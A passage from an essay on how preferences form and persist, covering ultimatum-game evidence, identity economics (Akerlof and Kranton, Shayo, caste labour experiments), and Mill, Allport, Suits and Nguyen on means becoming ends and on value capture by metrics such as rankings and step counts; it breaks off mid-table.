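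Pride can earn a responder more money in the ultimatum game for a similar reason. Suppose the players are dividing £10 and a proud responder would rather have nothing than accept less than £4. A proposer who knows this offers him £4, but offers only £1 to a responder who cares only about money, because he will accept it.

This works only if proposers can see pride or have reason to expect it. If they cannot tell the two kinds of responder apart, a proposer who offers £1 keeps £9 if the responder is money-minded and gets nothing if the responder is proud. If he offers £4, he keeps £6 for certain. The higher offer earns him more on average only if more than a third of responders are proud. If fewer are, proposers offer everyone £1, the proud refuse it, and their trait dies out.

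Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari developed this reasoning into the indirect evolutionary approach, in which preferences guide choices, choices determine material payoffs, and those payoffs determine which preferences spread. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) showed in *What to Maximize If You Must* that in almost every game, a player gains from having preferences that depart to some extent from his material interests, because of how the other players respond. Selection by material success therefore does not eliminate such preferences, and they can survive even when other players observe them imperfectly. The argument helps explain why people are capable of guilt, pride and loyalty at all, but it is much less useful for explaining why a person becomes loyal to a particular regiment or club.

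### Offers in fifteen societies and bids in a laboratory

Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and small farmers. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Carpenter (2005) reports in *Endogenous Social Preferences* that differences in how much people gain by cooperating and how much they take part in markets accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in average offers. Offers were higher where either was greater.

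Bowles had suspected that markets weaken generous habits, but here more trade was associated with more generous offers. However, the comparison uses only fifteen averages, and societies that trade a lot may differ in other ways. Offers are also an unreliable measure of generosity, because a selfish proposer who fears rejection will offer a good share too. Carpenter mentions resettled villagers in Zimbabwe who had better access to markets and made higher offers than villagers who had not moved. They may have offered more because they were less sure what their new neighbours would accept.

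In his own experiment, Carpenter measured generosity using choices that nobody could reject. Participants first made 24 choices between two ways of allocating money to themselves and a stranger. All but a control group then played one of several games for ten rounds. In the market game, four buyers bid for an item worth 10 francs to each of them, and a seller accepted or refused the highest bid. The average bid rose from 7.58 francs in the first round to 9.65 in the last, so by the end even a winning buyer gained almost nothing. After the games, all participants divided money with a stranger eight more times, and generosity cost them more in some cases than in others.

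Carpenter left out people whose first set of choices looked close to random. Of the 20 who remained in the market group, 11 counted as cooperative or altruistic before the game and 7 afterwards. Of the 19 who had played the ultimatum game with the same partner throughout, the number rose from 3 to 7. Carpenter found both shifts statistically significant. The market's effect remained when he controlled for how well the other players had treated each person.

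These groups are small, however, and the two measures do not match closely. Nearly half of the control group, who did nothing between the measurements, also moved between categories. Participants made their final choices right after the game, so the experiment cannot show that any change lasted until the next day. Carpenter thinks that his findings and those from the small-scale societies may both be right, because villagers may trade in small markets among people they know, whereas his buyers competed anonymously and usually lost.

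### East and West Germans after reunification

The German case involves a much longer exposure to different institutions and a much longer period afterwards. From 1945 to 1990, East Germans lived under a communist regime that intervened heavily in the economy and redistributed a lot of income. The Allies had drawn the border, so most people had not chosen a side based on their views about the state. After 1990, East and West Germans lived under the same system.

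Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, used surveys from 1997 and 2002 to compare what East and West Germans wanted from the state, such as support for people who were unemployed, ill or old. East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln recognised that 45 years of dictatorship might instead have turned East Germans against state control (quoted in Econlib, 2005). The difference remained after they allowed for economic incentives, which matter because poorer people have more to gain from redistribution. It was largest among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. The two groups were becoming more alike, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that full convergence would take one to two generations.

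Twenty-seven years after reunification, East Germans still favoured redistribution more than West Germans did, and the gap was closing more slowly than before. Evidence from people born after reunification suggests that parents had passed the preference on to their children, much as in Bisin and Verdier's model.

This evidence meets the persistence test far better than Carpenter's, because the regime that had rewarded such views no longer existed. But some three million people left East Germany before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and those who most disliked state control may have been the most likely to leave. Their departure would make the remaining older people more favourable to the state on average, even if communism had changed nobody's mind. The surveys may also have measured beliefs, not just preferences. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a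 summary of the study, mentions indoctrination in schools as a possible cause. A pupil who learned there that poverty comes from bad luck could want more redistribution without caring any more about the poor than a West German does.

### Weak preferences and the force of imitation

Cultures also have much in common. Most, for instance, use masks or face paint on some occasions. Acerbi and de Courson (2025) argue in *Weak individual preferences stabilize culture* that a slight preference can determine what a culture ends up with if everyone shares it and nobody learned it from others. In three of the four cases they model, any such preference is enough, however much people imitate one another.

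The reasoning is easiest to follow for a trait that varies by degrees, such as how sweet people make their tea. Suppose that everyone slightly prefers a sweetness of 1. In each round, people move part of the way towards the average of three others chosen at random, and they also move 2 per cent of the way towards 1. Imitation brings people closer together but, on average, doesn't make the tea sweeter or less sweet. The preference always moves people towards 1, so the gap between the average sweetness and 1 halves about every 34 rounds.

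Imitating prestigious people does not stop this process if their prestige is unrelated to the trait. When there are two options, it even helps the preferred one win sooner, because copying only a few people makes chance swings bigger. If a swing eliminates the preferred option, some people will choose it again unprompted, but once everyone has it, nobody wants to switch back.

The exception is a choice between two options in which people follow the majority. If each person looks at three others and adopts whichever option most of them have, while a fraction α of those without option A switch to it because they prefer it, the share *p* with option A changes in each round by

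*p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) + α(1 − *p*)

The first part is negative whenever A is in the minority. Dividing the whole expression by 1 − *p* leaves *p*(2*p* − 1) + α, and *p*(2*p* − 1) is never lower than −1/8, so A takes over from any starting point if α is greater than 1/8. If α is 0.1, A takes over only if more than about 36 per cent of people have it at the start. Otherwise its share settles at about 14 per cent. A small increase in α that takes it past 1/8 can therefore make an option that has long been rare suddenly spread to everyone.

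In all four cases people imitate others whatever their traits, but parents in Bisin and Verdier's model try to pass on their own trait. In the example above, trait A settled at 60 per cent. If 2 per cent of the people with trait B also switch to A in each generation because they prefer it, A settles at about 63 per cent. Trait B survives because B parents try harder as their numbers fall. Weak preferences therefore decide the outcome when social influence favours no particular trait, but not necessarily when families, churches or governments promote particular traits. Acerbi and de Courson expect that real people imitate some traits more readily than others, and they think this strengthens their case, because features of the traits then guide the imitation.

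They also assume that the underlying preference stays the same. *The Logic of Fashion Cycles* models people who can gain or lose a preference for a trait by copying others, just as they can gain or lose the trait itself. Such a preference would not favor one direction for long enough to produce Acerbi and de Courson's result.

*Endogenizing Cultural Preferences*, a blog post from April 2025, responds to them from a sociologist's point of view and largely accepts the challenge. The post calls the argument "radically interesting" and admits that sociologists are not good at predicting why people come to prefer one thing to another. Theories of conformity explain why people become alike, but not what they will agree on.

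Acerbi and de Courson's examples include tonal music and portraits whose subjects look straight at the viewer, both of which may appeal to people everywhere. A widespread liking for contests could similarly help explain why so many countries have sports leagues. It would not explain why a girl supports one of her city's two clubs while her cousin across town supports the other, because neither cousin was born preferring either club.

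## The case for putting identity in the utility function

Two cousins who support different football clubs would each feel like a traitor in the other's scarf, however they came to support those clubs. That feeling lowers their utility, although no price or rule imposes it. Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, proposed that economists include such losses in the utility function. People place themselves and others in social categories, such as men and women or soldiers and civilians, and each category has norms for how its members should behave. Someone who breaks the norms of their own category feels anxious or ashamed, and so loses utility.

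### Self-image as a source of utility

Akerlof and Kranton write the utility of a person *j* as

*U*ⱼ = *U*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ, *a*₋ⱼ, *I*ⱼ), where *I*ⱼ = *I*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ, *a*₋ⱼ; *c*ⱼ, εⱼ, *P*)

In a standard model, person *j*'s utility already depends on her own actions, *a*ⱼ, and everyone else's, *a*₋ⱼ, because together they determine what she consumes. Putting identity in the utility function adds *I*ⱼ, her self-image. Her self-image depends on those same actions and on *c*ⱼ, the categories to which she assigns herself and everyone else. It also depends on her given characteristics, εⱼ, and on the prescriptions, *P*, which set out how people in each category should behave and what they should ideally be like. Belonging to a high-status category may improve her self-image by itself. Identity utility is whatever she gains or loses through *I*ⱼ.

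In 2000 Akerlof and Kranton avoided the word "norm" because many economists used it for a rule that people obey to escape punishment. They meant rules that people have internalised and follow mostly to preserve their self-image.

Because other people's actions also affect self-image, one person can hurt another without taking anything from them. Suppose a carpentry job would give a woman 10 units of utility, but she would lose 4 because doing "a man's job" hurts her self-image. Her presence would also hurt a male colleague's self-image, lowering his utility by 5. He could restore his self-image by harassing her, which would lower his utility by 3 and hers by 8. He would do it, since he would lose 3 instead of 5. She foresees this and stays away, because taking the job would leave her 2 worse off. A fine for harassment that lowered his utility by more than 2 would stop him. She would then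 take the job and gain 6, while he would lose 5.

Akerlof and Kranton described a case like this by telephone to 70 households in Fremont, California, and asked why the man might behave this way. Of those who responded, 84 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that he felt less masculine, while only 36 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that he feared for his wage. The answers are evidence of how people explain harassment, but weaker evidence of why men do it.

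### How West Point makes officers

Armies go further than most employers in trying to change how people see themselves. Akerlof and Kranton (2005), in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, took the United States military academy at West Point as their main case, relying on David Lipsky, who followed a company of cadets for four years. On the first day, new cadets strip to their underwear, have their hair cut off and put on uniforms. They then salute an older cadet and recite a set sentence, over and over, while he reprimands them for every mistake. By graduation, if the academy has succeeded, they would feel bad about themselves if they fell short of what an officer should be.

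The army has good reason to change identities, because an officer's effort matters most in battle, where superiors can hardly observe it and would struggle to reward it. Changing identities is also easier in an army than in most workplaces, because many recruits are willing to change when they join, they live apart from civilians, and they find it hard to quit.

Military pay appears to fit this account. Officers have traditionally been paid by rank and seniority, and their pay rises less steeply from rank to rank than pay in corporations. Akerlof and Kranton infer that identity takes the place of incentive pay, but they also report a rival explanation from the economists Beth Asch and John Warner. An army cannot hire its generals from outside, so it must pay well at the bottom to attract people who might become generals, which narrows the pay gaps between ranks.

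The academy may have changed what cadets want, or it may only have controlled what they did while they were there. One graduate, Matt, looked for a civilian job after his five years of compulsory service and complained that the companies talked only about money, when "what was important to me" was service. He was judging civilian life by a military standard, as the persistence test requires, but he may have valued service before he went to West Point. A study of American soldiers in the Second World War described how recruits at first acted tough to avoid their comrades' ridicule, and later did so to satisfy their own consciences.

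### What an outsider's effort costs

To compare identity with pay, Akerlof and Kranton use a simpler utility function for a worker:

*U* = ln *y* − *e* + *I*꜀ − *t*꜀|*e**(*c*) − *e*|

Here *y* is income, and the logarithm means that each extra pound matters less than the last, so the worker dislikes risk. Effort is *e*. The category *c* is either insider, someone who identifies with the firm, or outsider. *I*꜀ is the utility of belonging to that category, *e**(*c*) is the effort its norms call for, and *t*꜀ is the utility lost for each unit of departure from that ideal. Insiders think they should work hard, and outsiders think they should do as little as possible. The employer can see whether revenue is high or low but cannot see effort, so it has to pay more when revenue is high.

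Suppose that the effort of working hard lowers a worker's utility by 0.2 and raises the chance of high revenue, and so of high pay, from 0.4 to 0.8. A worker whose utility doesn't depend on identity will work hard if 0.4 times the logarithm of the ratio of high to low pay is at least 0.2, which requires a ratio of about 1.65. If *t* is 0.5, an insider who slacks also loses 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, in identity utility, so pay has to make up only the other 0.1, and a ratio of 1.28 is enough. An outsider loses 0.1 in identity utility by working hard, so pay has to make up 0.3, and the ratio rises to 2.12.

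The employer also has to offer enough to keep the worker. If each could earn a certain £100 a day elsewhere for low effort, and *I*꜀ is zero, the cheapest contracts that secure high effort are these:

| | Ratio | Low pay | High pay | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Insider** | 1.28 | £100 | £128 | £123 |
| **No identity at stake** | 1.65 | £82 | £135 | £124 |
| **Outsider** | 2.12 | £74 | £157 | £140 |

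Turning an outsider into an insider saves the employer about £17.50 a day. About £13 of that is compensation the employer no longer owes the worker for acting against his norms. The rest comes from steadier pay, because a worker who dislikes risk will accept a lower average wage if it varies less. An employer who wants high effort therefore gains from a programme that changes a worker's identity if it costs less than the total saved while the worker stays.

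Nearly all the saving here comes from ending the outsider's hostility, since employing an insider instead of a worker who doesn't care either way saves less than £2 a day. If insiders also took pride in belonging, with *I*꜀ at 0.1, they would accept about 10 per cent less in good times and bad, and the average would fall to £111. Akerlof and Kranton expect the investment to pay best where effort is hard to observe, where output depends on exertion at peak times, or where workers particularly dislike risk.

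Close supervision can undo the investment. In their second model, workers who know that their supervisor reports on them see him as part of management and become outsiders. If he does not report on them, they identify with their workgroup and follow its norm, which is less effort than the firm wants but possibly more than an outsider would give. In 1931, workers under observation in a separate room at Western Electric had settled on a norm of two telephone switches a day. When a strict inspector arrived, they sabotaged his work and the norm collapsed. The company had to move him elsewhere.

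The formula adds the value of pay to the value of identity, so more pay can never weaken a worker's attachment. Evidence from West Point itself suggests that it might. Wrzesniewski, Schwartz and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Types Of Motives Don't Multiply The Motivation Of West Point Cadets*, followed more than 10,000 cadets. Those with stronger motives internal to military service were more likely to become officers, stay beyond the minimum period and win early promotion, but the link was weaker among cadets who also had instrumental motives. The motives were not randomly assigned, so cadets with mixed motives may have differed in other ways, but the additive formula does not predict this pattern.

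### Why poorer voters may choose the nation

Akerlof and Kranton's worker is an insider or an outsider before the calculation starts. Shayo (2009), in *A Model of Social Identity with an Application to Political Economy*, lets the calculation settle which group a person identifies with. Someone who identifies with a group *J* has utility

*U* = π − β*d*² + γ*S*

where π is income after tax, *d* is the person's distance from the typical member of *J*, and *S* is the status of *J*. Distance covers any attribute, such as language or accent, and counts an attribute for more when people pay more attention to it. Status depends on how well the group does compared with a rival group, and on other things such as a nation's military power. People tend towards groups that have high status and resemble them. Shayo does not suppose that they deliberately choose an identity, only that a stable society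 will look as if they had.

In Shayo's example, 70 per cent of voters earn 50 and the rest earn 150, so the average is 80. The government taxes all incomes at one rate and divides the revenue equally, after a loss that grows with the rate. The poor are the majority, so they get the rate they want. The weight on status, γ, is 0.1.

| What poor voters care about | Tax rate | Income of the poor | Income of the rich | Nation's lead in status over the poor class |
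|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Income only** | 37.5% | 55.6 | 118.1 | 36.9 |
| **Income and nation** | 34% | 55.6 | 121.5 | 41.3 |
| **Income and class** | 50% | 55.0 | 105.0 | 20.0 |

A poor voter matches her class exactly but earns 30 less than the national average. With a weight of 0.03 on income differences, her squared distance from the nation is 0.03 × 900, or 27. If β equals γ, she identifies with the nation when its status exceeds her class's by more than 27. At a tax rate of 34 per cent, the nation's status lead is 41.3, so she identifies with the nation and votes for 34 per cent again. At 50 per cent, the poor are closer to the rich and the lead is only 20, so she identifies with her class and votes for 50 per cent again. Both outcomes sustain themselves, so two countries with the same incomes can settle on different tax rates because of their histories.

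In this example, the poor who identify with the nation end up slightly richer than those who identify with their class, because class voters give up some income to narrow the gap with the rich. The rich have less reason to be nationalists. They earn 70 more than the average, so they are further from the typical citizen, and they can identify with a high-status class instead. A foreign threat can make nationality more salient and push the poor towards identifying with the nation. So can immigration, if it makes the working class less alike.

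Surveys from the 1990s fit much of this. In all 22 democracies that Shayo examined, people with lower incomes tended to identify more strongly with the nation, though in a few the difference could have been due to chance. In 26 of 30 surveys, people who were very proud of their nation supported redistribution less than people of similar income and schooling who were not proud. The pattern was weak in poorer countries and hard to see in Belgium, Italy and Spain, where region may matter more than class. These are correlations, and taxes may affect identity as well as the reverse, as Shayo's own model implies. In a parallel model from Lindqvist and Östling's *Identity and Redistribution* (2008), the poor identify by class when taxes are high, but at least some identify with their ethnic group when taxes are low.

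In one of these tests, the long-established democracies that redistributed most had the least national pride, as Shayo's account predicts. National identification alone accounted for 60 to 72 per cent of the variation in redistribution, depending on the survey. The account could have failed this test. Many people believe that the welfare state makes Europeans proud of their countries, and if that effect were strong enough, the countries that redistribute most would also be the proudest.

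### Whether identity explains too much

Other uses of identity are harder to disprove, because a worker can be labelled an insider if he tries hard and an outsider if he slacks. Akerlof and Kranton discuss Mike, a steelworker who did his job, hated his foreman and got into tavern brawls after work. They say he fits their model exactly, as an outsider whom money had induced to act against his norms. Stigler and Becker's complaint that changes in taste have endless degrees of freedom applies here with some force.

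Some of Akerlof and Kranton's own remarks strengthen the objection. In a 1991 American survey, 82 per cent of employees disagreed that they had little loyalty to their organisation. Firms may have created that loyalty, workers may have chosen employers who already shared their values, or they may have adopted the firm's values to feel consistent. Akerlof and Kranton point out that all three explanations fit their framework, but only the first means that firms deliberately changed what people want. They also grant that workgroup norms look the same from outside as self-interested cooperation among people who expect to keep dealing with one another. The pay result doesn't require identity either, because a worker who simply found high effort more tiring, so that it lowered utility by 0.3 instead of 0.2, would also need a ratio of 2.12.

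Their best defence is that researchers can observe a society's categories because its people commonly understand them. An economist who establishes the categories and norms before predicting behaviour cannot invent a norm to fit whatever happens.

Critics also asked where the categories and norms come from. The economist Ben Fine, who has long objected to mainstream economists colonising other social sciences, complained that Akerlof and Kranton treated identity as one more variable in a utility function and gave it no social substance. Tom Slee was kinder to their later book. In *"Identity Economics" by George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton* (2010), he thought it an important achievement to join the two traditions while respecting both.

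Kranton (2016) writes in *Identity Economics 2016* that the pair at first answered such critics by pointing to research outside economics. She later replied that in the short run people take categories, norms and their own identities as given, in the medium run they may change their identity, and in the long run everything can change. Economists have since studied some of the long-run causes. American men whose mothers went out to work during the Second World War were more likely to have wives who worked. In the part of the old Russian Empire where Jews had to live and were confined to certain trades, people today support market reforms less than their neighbours across the former boundary, although almost no Jews remain.

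Other economists derive identities from a desire for esteem. Christine Binzel and Jean-Paul Carvalho argue that unemployed Egyptian graduates turned to religious devotion as a standard they could meet when economic success was out of reach. Kranton says they chose religion rather than, say, sport because families already taught it and political interests promoted it. She concludes that this research resolves the critics' objections. It does so for particular times and places, but the general function still leaves *P* unspecified, so researchers have to fill it in with local knowledge. The esteem theories also reintroduce a fixed underlying desire, with society only giving people different ways to satisfy it.

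### Platoons, castes and a workshop on purpose

Psychologists had found that people favour strangers who share a randomly assigned label. *The Impact of Group Membership on Cooperation and Norm Enforcement* (Goette, Huffman and Meier, 2006) looked for the same effect in real groups. The Swiss Army assigned trainee officers at random to platoons for four weeks, so like-minded people could not have sought each other out. In the third week, the trainees played prisoner's dilemmas and cooperated more with members of their own platoon than with others, as if the weight *w* in the loyal player's payoffs had risen. They did not punish outsiders out of spite. *Group Membership, Competition, and Altruistic versus Antisocial Punishment* (2010), a later study of 525 officers, found the extra cooperation even without competition between platoons. But the trainees in the first study were still living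 and training together when they played, so that study fails the persistence test.

The strongest evidence that identity can outweigh money comes from rural India. In *Does Identity Affect Labor Supply?*, Oh (2023) first asked local people in Odisha which tasks they associated with which castes and how the castes ranked. Washing clothes, for example, is associated with the Dhoba caste, while washing farm tools is associated with no caste. She then offered 630 male labourers one-day jobs making paper bags, which included some time working in private on one extra task. When that task was associated with a higher caste than their own, workers were 23 percentage points less likely to accept the job than when the extra task was a similar one linked to no caste. When it was associated with a lower caste, they were 51 points less likely to accept. Workers showed no such reluctance when the task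 was associated with their own caste.

Oh then offered another 106 men bonuses of up to 3,000 rupees, ten times the daily wage, to switch tasks. Forty-three per cent turned down even the largest bonus to avoid ten minutes of another caste's work, 28 percentage points more than for the comparison tasks. Their answers were much the same whether or not others would learn of them, so fear of gossip cannot explain much of the refusal. Oh also established the norms beforehand, which avoids the charge that she invented them to fit the results.

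The refusals do not fit the 2005 formula well. In that formula, a small departure from the ideal lowers utility only slightly, but these men refused to do even a few minutes of the work. Most of those who did agree wanted a bonus of no more than a tenth of a day's pay. Some people seem unwilling to break a norm at almost any price, while others of the same caste hardly mind. The caste system long predates Oh's experiment, so the experiment measures how strongly an identity affects people's choices but does not show how they acquired it.

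Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning at Work*, followed 2,976 white-collar employees at a large consumer goods company for two years. The company invited a random group of them to a workshop on finding their purpose in life. The invitation reduced the share of employees rated below standard by 2.6 percentage points, from 10.4 per cent. About half of that improvement came from poor performers leaving and half from people doing better in the same job. The estimated return to the company was 3.8 per cent if the gains lasted one year and at least 72 per cent if they lasted two.

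This supports Akerlof and Kranton's idea that an employer can profit by making effort feel less burdensome. But West Point teaches every cadet the same ideal, whereas this workshop asked employees what mattered to them, and some decided that their job did not. The workshop may even have weakened an older identity based on gender. Among invited employees, men and women differed less in their stated priorities than among those not invited, though fewer than half of the employees answered the survey. Company records also showed that the invited men were more likely to take parental leave.

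## The case that created targets become ends in themselves

A West Point cadet may at first obey only to avoid a reprimand, and later want to be a good officer for its own sake. Akerlof and Kranton can represent that change by moving the cadet into a new category with new norms, but their utility function does not explain how a person comes to want something they first did for a reward. Philosophers and psychologists have tried to explain this, often starting with the example of money.

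### Mill on the love of money

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill argued that happiness, meaning pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing people want as an end. He therefore had to explain why people also seem to want money, power, fame and virtue for their own sake.

Mill wrote that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and that people at first want it only for what it buys. But money helps to satisfy so many wants that people come to associate it with satisfaction, and eventually they want to have it whether or not they will spend it. Mill observed that the desire to own money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while people's desires for the things it buys are fading. He thought power and fame get most of their attraction in the same way, though both also bring some immediate pleasure. He thought people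 come to want most of the great objects of human life for their own sake through this process, whereas Robbins later dismissed the miser as a monstrosity. Mill also welcomed the process, because people who wanted only what they wanted at birth would have few sources of happiness.

To fit this into his theory, Mill wrote that money had become part of the person's happiness. G. E. Moore ridiculed the idea in the chapter "Hedonism" of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore objected that coins are not part of anyone's pleasant feelings, and that Mill had broken down the distinction between means and ends on which his own theory depended. If the miser wants coins for the pleasure of owning them, they are still a means, and if he wants the coins themselves, pleasure is not the only thing people want. This is a serious problem for Mill's claim that happiness is the only end, but not for his observation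 about misers, since either way the miser now cares about owning money apart from anything it could buy.

But he may only have a strong habit. Mill distinguished desire from will, and held that people can go on doing from habit what they no longer desire for itself. The persistence test cannot tell the two apart, because Bowles counts habits as preferences and a habit can outlast the setting that formed it. Offering the person another way to get the same result helps. Suppose a man has put £10 in a tin every Friday for forty years. If he loves money, he will move it to a bank that he trusts and that pays interest. If he only has a habit, he will keep filling the tin. Mill also suggests that people who want a thing for itself are happy to have it and unhappy when they fail to get it, so it matters how the man would feel if someone stole the tin. But Mill relied on introspection and on watching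 other people, and he made no such comparison. He made it plausible that a means can become an end, but did not show how often the result is more than a habit.

### Motives that outlive their origins

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) collected more evidence. Many psychologists of his time traced all adult motives to a few instincts. William McDougall, for instance, attributed a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac to the parental instinct. Allport replied that a motive grows out of earlier ones but no longer depends on them, which he called functional autonomy. A sailor may first go to sea to earn a living, and still long for the sea years later as a wealthy banker. A student may choose a course because it meets at a convenient hour and become absorbed in the subject for life.

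Allport's evidence is uneven. Rats that had learned a long route to a goal kept using it for a time after they had learned a short one. An experimenter coated other rats' ears with an irritant, and they were still scratching a month later, when a microscope showed no trace of irritation. These animals had habits, like the man who goes on filling his tin. Factory workers who sped up for a special incentive kept up the faster pace after it ended, but that may also have been habit. The banker and the student are better examples of a new end, since the banker would presumably be glad of a yacht and the student reads books that nobody assigned, but Allport offers them as everyday illustrations rather than data.

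Behaviourists explained a longing differently, as a response to some stimulus that once accompanied the activity. On this view, a man who used to fish on warm June days feels like fishing whenever the temperature is the same. Allport objected that this leaves people's interests almost entirely to chance, whereas someone with a strong interest seeks out whatever sustains it.

McDougall's objection was harder to answer. He argued that if a means can turn into a motive, perfected skills should become ever stronger motives. Yet adults are expert at walking and dressing, and they seldom do either for its own sake. Allport conceded the point and narrowed his theory. He now argued that a skill motivates people while they are still mastering it, so a learner is eager to drive, while an experienced driver just wants to get somewhere. Art, science and love continue to motivate people because they never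 fully master them.

If Allport is right, the design of a created target should affect how long people keep wanting it. A typing certificate should lose its appeal once someone has it, while a league title or a place in a ranking should keep its appeal because a new season starts every year and a rival can always overtake the leader.

### Trying to win without wanting to have won

The league title raises a further difficulty, because people can badly want to win on Saturday afternoon and not care by the evening. Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, explained why a game needs a goal with little value outside it. Every game has what he called a pre-lusory goal, a state of affairs describable without mentioning the game, such as a golf ball being in a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways to achieve it, so golfers may not carry the ball to the hole. Players accept these rules only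 because the rules make the activity possible. Suits summarized playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

*On the Concept of a Game* argues that Suits's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for something to be a game. In *Games and the art of agency* (2019), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen agrees that the definition is incomplete, since some role-playing games have no obstacles. But he needs it only to describe one kind of play.

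Within that kind, Nguyen distinguishes two motives. In achievement play, people play because they want to win, or want what winning brings. In striving play, they take up the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. Nguyen played racquetball with his wife for health and enjoyment. If a professional had offered free lessons to him but not to her, he could sensibly have refused, because winning too easily would have spoiled the games. Similarly, the best moment in the party game Twister is when everyone falls over, but it is only funny if they were all trying to stay up.

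A striving player, who tries to win for the sake of the struggle, has to forget that larger purpose for a while. Nguyen tells of a ten-year-old who was beating his father at Monopoly and enjoyed it so much that he kept giving his father money to prolong the game. If the struggle is the point, the boy was being logical, but nobody can play a tense game that way. Nguyen concludes that players set up temporary aims inside their ordinary ones. They pursue winning as if it were a final end, and drop that aim if the game stops being fun or the fire alarm goes off.

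A model with one fixed ranking has difficulty explaining this. Suppose a player values a close match at 10 and a one-sided match at 2, and that winning adds *v*. He and his wife are evenly matched. Lessons would raise his chance of winning a match from 0.5 to 0.9 but make it one-sided, so he would gain 0.4*v* and lose 8. He refuses them, which implies that *v* is less than 20. Early in the next match, he sees a shot that would also raise his chance from 0.5 to 0.9 and make the rest of the match one-sided. He takes it without hesitating, which implies that *v* is more than 20, so no single value of *v* fits both choices.

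A modeller can get round this by making *v* high on the court and low elsewhere, or by having the player rank how he plays as well as the result, so that he prefers a match in which he did his best to one in which he held back. Either change makes his choices consistent. But under the second, he takes the shot in order to have had a proper match, and a player who kept that reason in mind would be back in the boy's position. The fixed ranking can still summarise his choices, though it no longer describes what he is trying to do when he takes the shot.

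Some philosophers doubt that a temporary end is a real one. Elijah Millgram imagines a car salesman who takes a pill that makes him want moon-roofs, so that he can sell them with conviction. When he loses the job and can buy a car at a discount, he won't pay extra for a moon-roof, because he knows why he wanted one. Millgram concludes that people cannot acquire a genuine desire just because it would be useful to have it. Nguyen answers that the salesman only needed to have the desire, while a game player must act on his desire to win in order to have the struggle he wants. The player's reason for wanting to win is therefore also a reason to try to win.

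In *Competition as Cooperation*, Nguyen discusses a different objection, made by the philosopher of sport Scott Kretchmar. Kretchmar argues that athletes want to have won, and that talk of the joy of the contest sounds like something losers tell themselves afterwards. Many athletes surely are like this, and Nguyen does not claim that everyone plays for the struggle. His examples show that people can adopt an end and later drop it, but not how often they do. A striving player really is trying to win during the match, but he fails the persistence test as soon as it is over.

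### How a score takes over

Nguyen thinks scores outside games can be harder to stop caring about than scores in games. A relative of his went on holiday in Europe with two friends, John and Shelley, who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

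In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) defines the phenomenon by three conditions. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming, such as wanting to be healthy. Their surroundings offer an explicit and usually simpler version of those values, such as a step count. That version then comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life, although they haven't adapted it to themselves. The definition applies even if they agreed to this, as many people do when they buy a Fitbit hoping the numbers will get them moving.

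He argues that the simpler version is attractive for much the same reason as a game. People often cannot say exactly what they value or whether they have achieved it. With a score they can do both, and other people can easily understand the result. An academic may struggle to explain why a paper is good, but anyone can see that one citation count is higher than another. However, players normally finish a game and put it away, while citation counting has no set end.

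Nguyen argues that better scores would not solve the problem because institutions need measures that work the same way everywhere. He borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only local people could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, which suits a distant official but leaves out what a family most needs to know, which is whether the land can support them. Someone who adopts an institution's measure as a personal value takes on a standard that suits the institution's record-keeping.

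### What rankings did to law schools

Nguyen's main evidence comes from *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), a study of the *US News & World Report* law school rankings by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Nguyen reports their finding that before these rankings, there were none like them, and schools pursued different missions. Some concentrated on legal research or corporate law, and others on serving poor or minority communities. Applicants learned about schools by reading, visiting and asking people, and many had to work out what they wanted from a legal career as they did so.

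The ranking depended most on the grades and admission test scores of new students and on how many graduates found jobs. A school that focused on a mission the formula ignored fell in the ranking, and then quickly lost donations and applicants. Espeland and Sauder found that most schools gave up their distinctive missions and reorganised admissions and teaching around the formula. They also studied online discussions among applicants and found that the ranking came to dominate most applicants' choices. Many applicants seemed to assume that they should go to the "best" school that would admit them, and that the ranking determined which school was best.

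Nguyen does not treat the schools as a clear case of value capture, because a dean who cared as much as ever about the local community would still have had to chase the ranking to keep the school's income. Nguyen thinks most of the applicants did come to care about rank itself, but that is harder to establish. Employers also looked at rank, so an applicant who wrote only about rankings may have been thinking about jobs. The discussions took place while a great deal depended on the ranking, so they do not show whether applicants still cared about rank once they had secure careers, which is what the persistence test would require.

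The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry describes a case with smaller rewards. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind it published the ranking with a long report warning that the numbers were a gross simplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became intent on moving up the list, although no money or other concrete reward depended on their rank. Ministers may still have wanted a better rank to impress voters or foreign governments.

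### Three colleagues with step counters

People can easily mistake other uses of a score for value capture. Suppose an office holds a month-long step contest with no prize, and three colleagues, Ruth, Owen and Meg, each walk 12,000 steps a day.

Ruth wants to be healthier and uses her step count as a convenient proxy for health. Every few weeks she asks herself whether the walking is doing her any good. Owen joined because contests are fun, and he walks round his kitchen at eleven at night to stay ahead of the accounts department. Meg also started for her health, but she has stopped asking whether the steps are helping.

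Their behaviour differs only when something changes, such as when walking starts to hurt their knees and the steps no longer help their health, or when the month ends and the steps no longer count towards the contest.

| | Walking hurts their knees | The contest ends |
|---|---|---|
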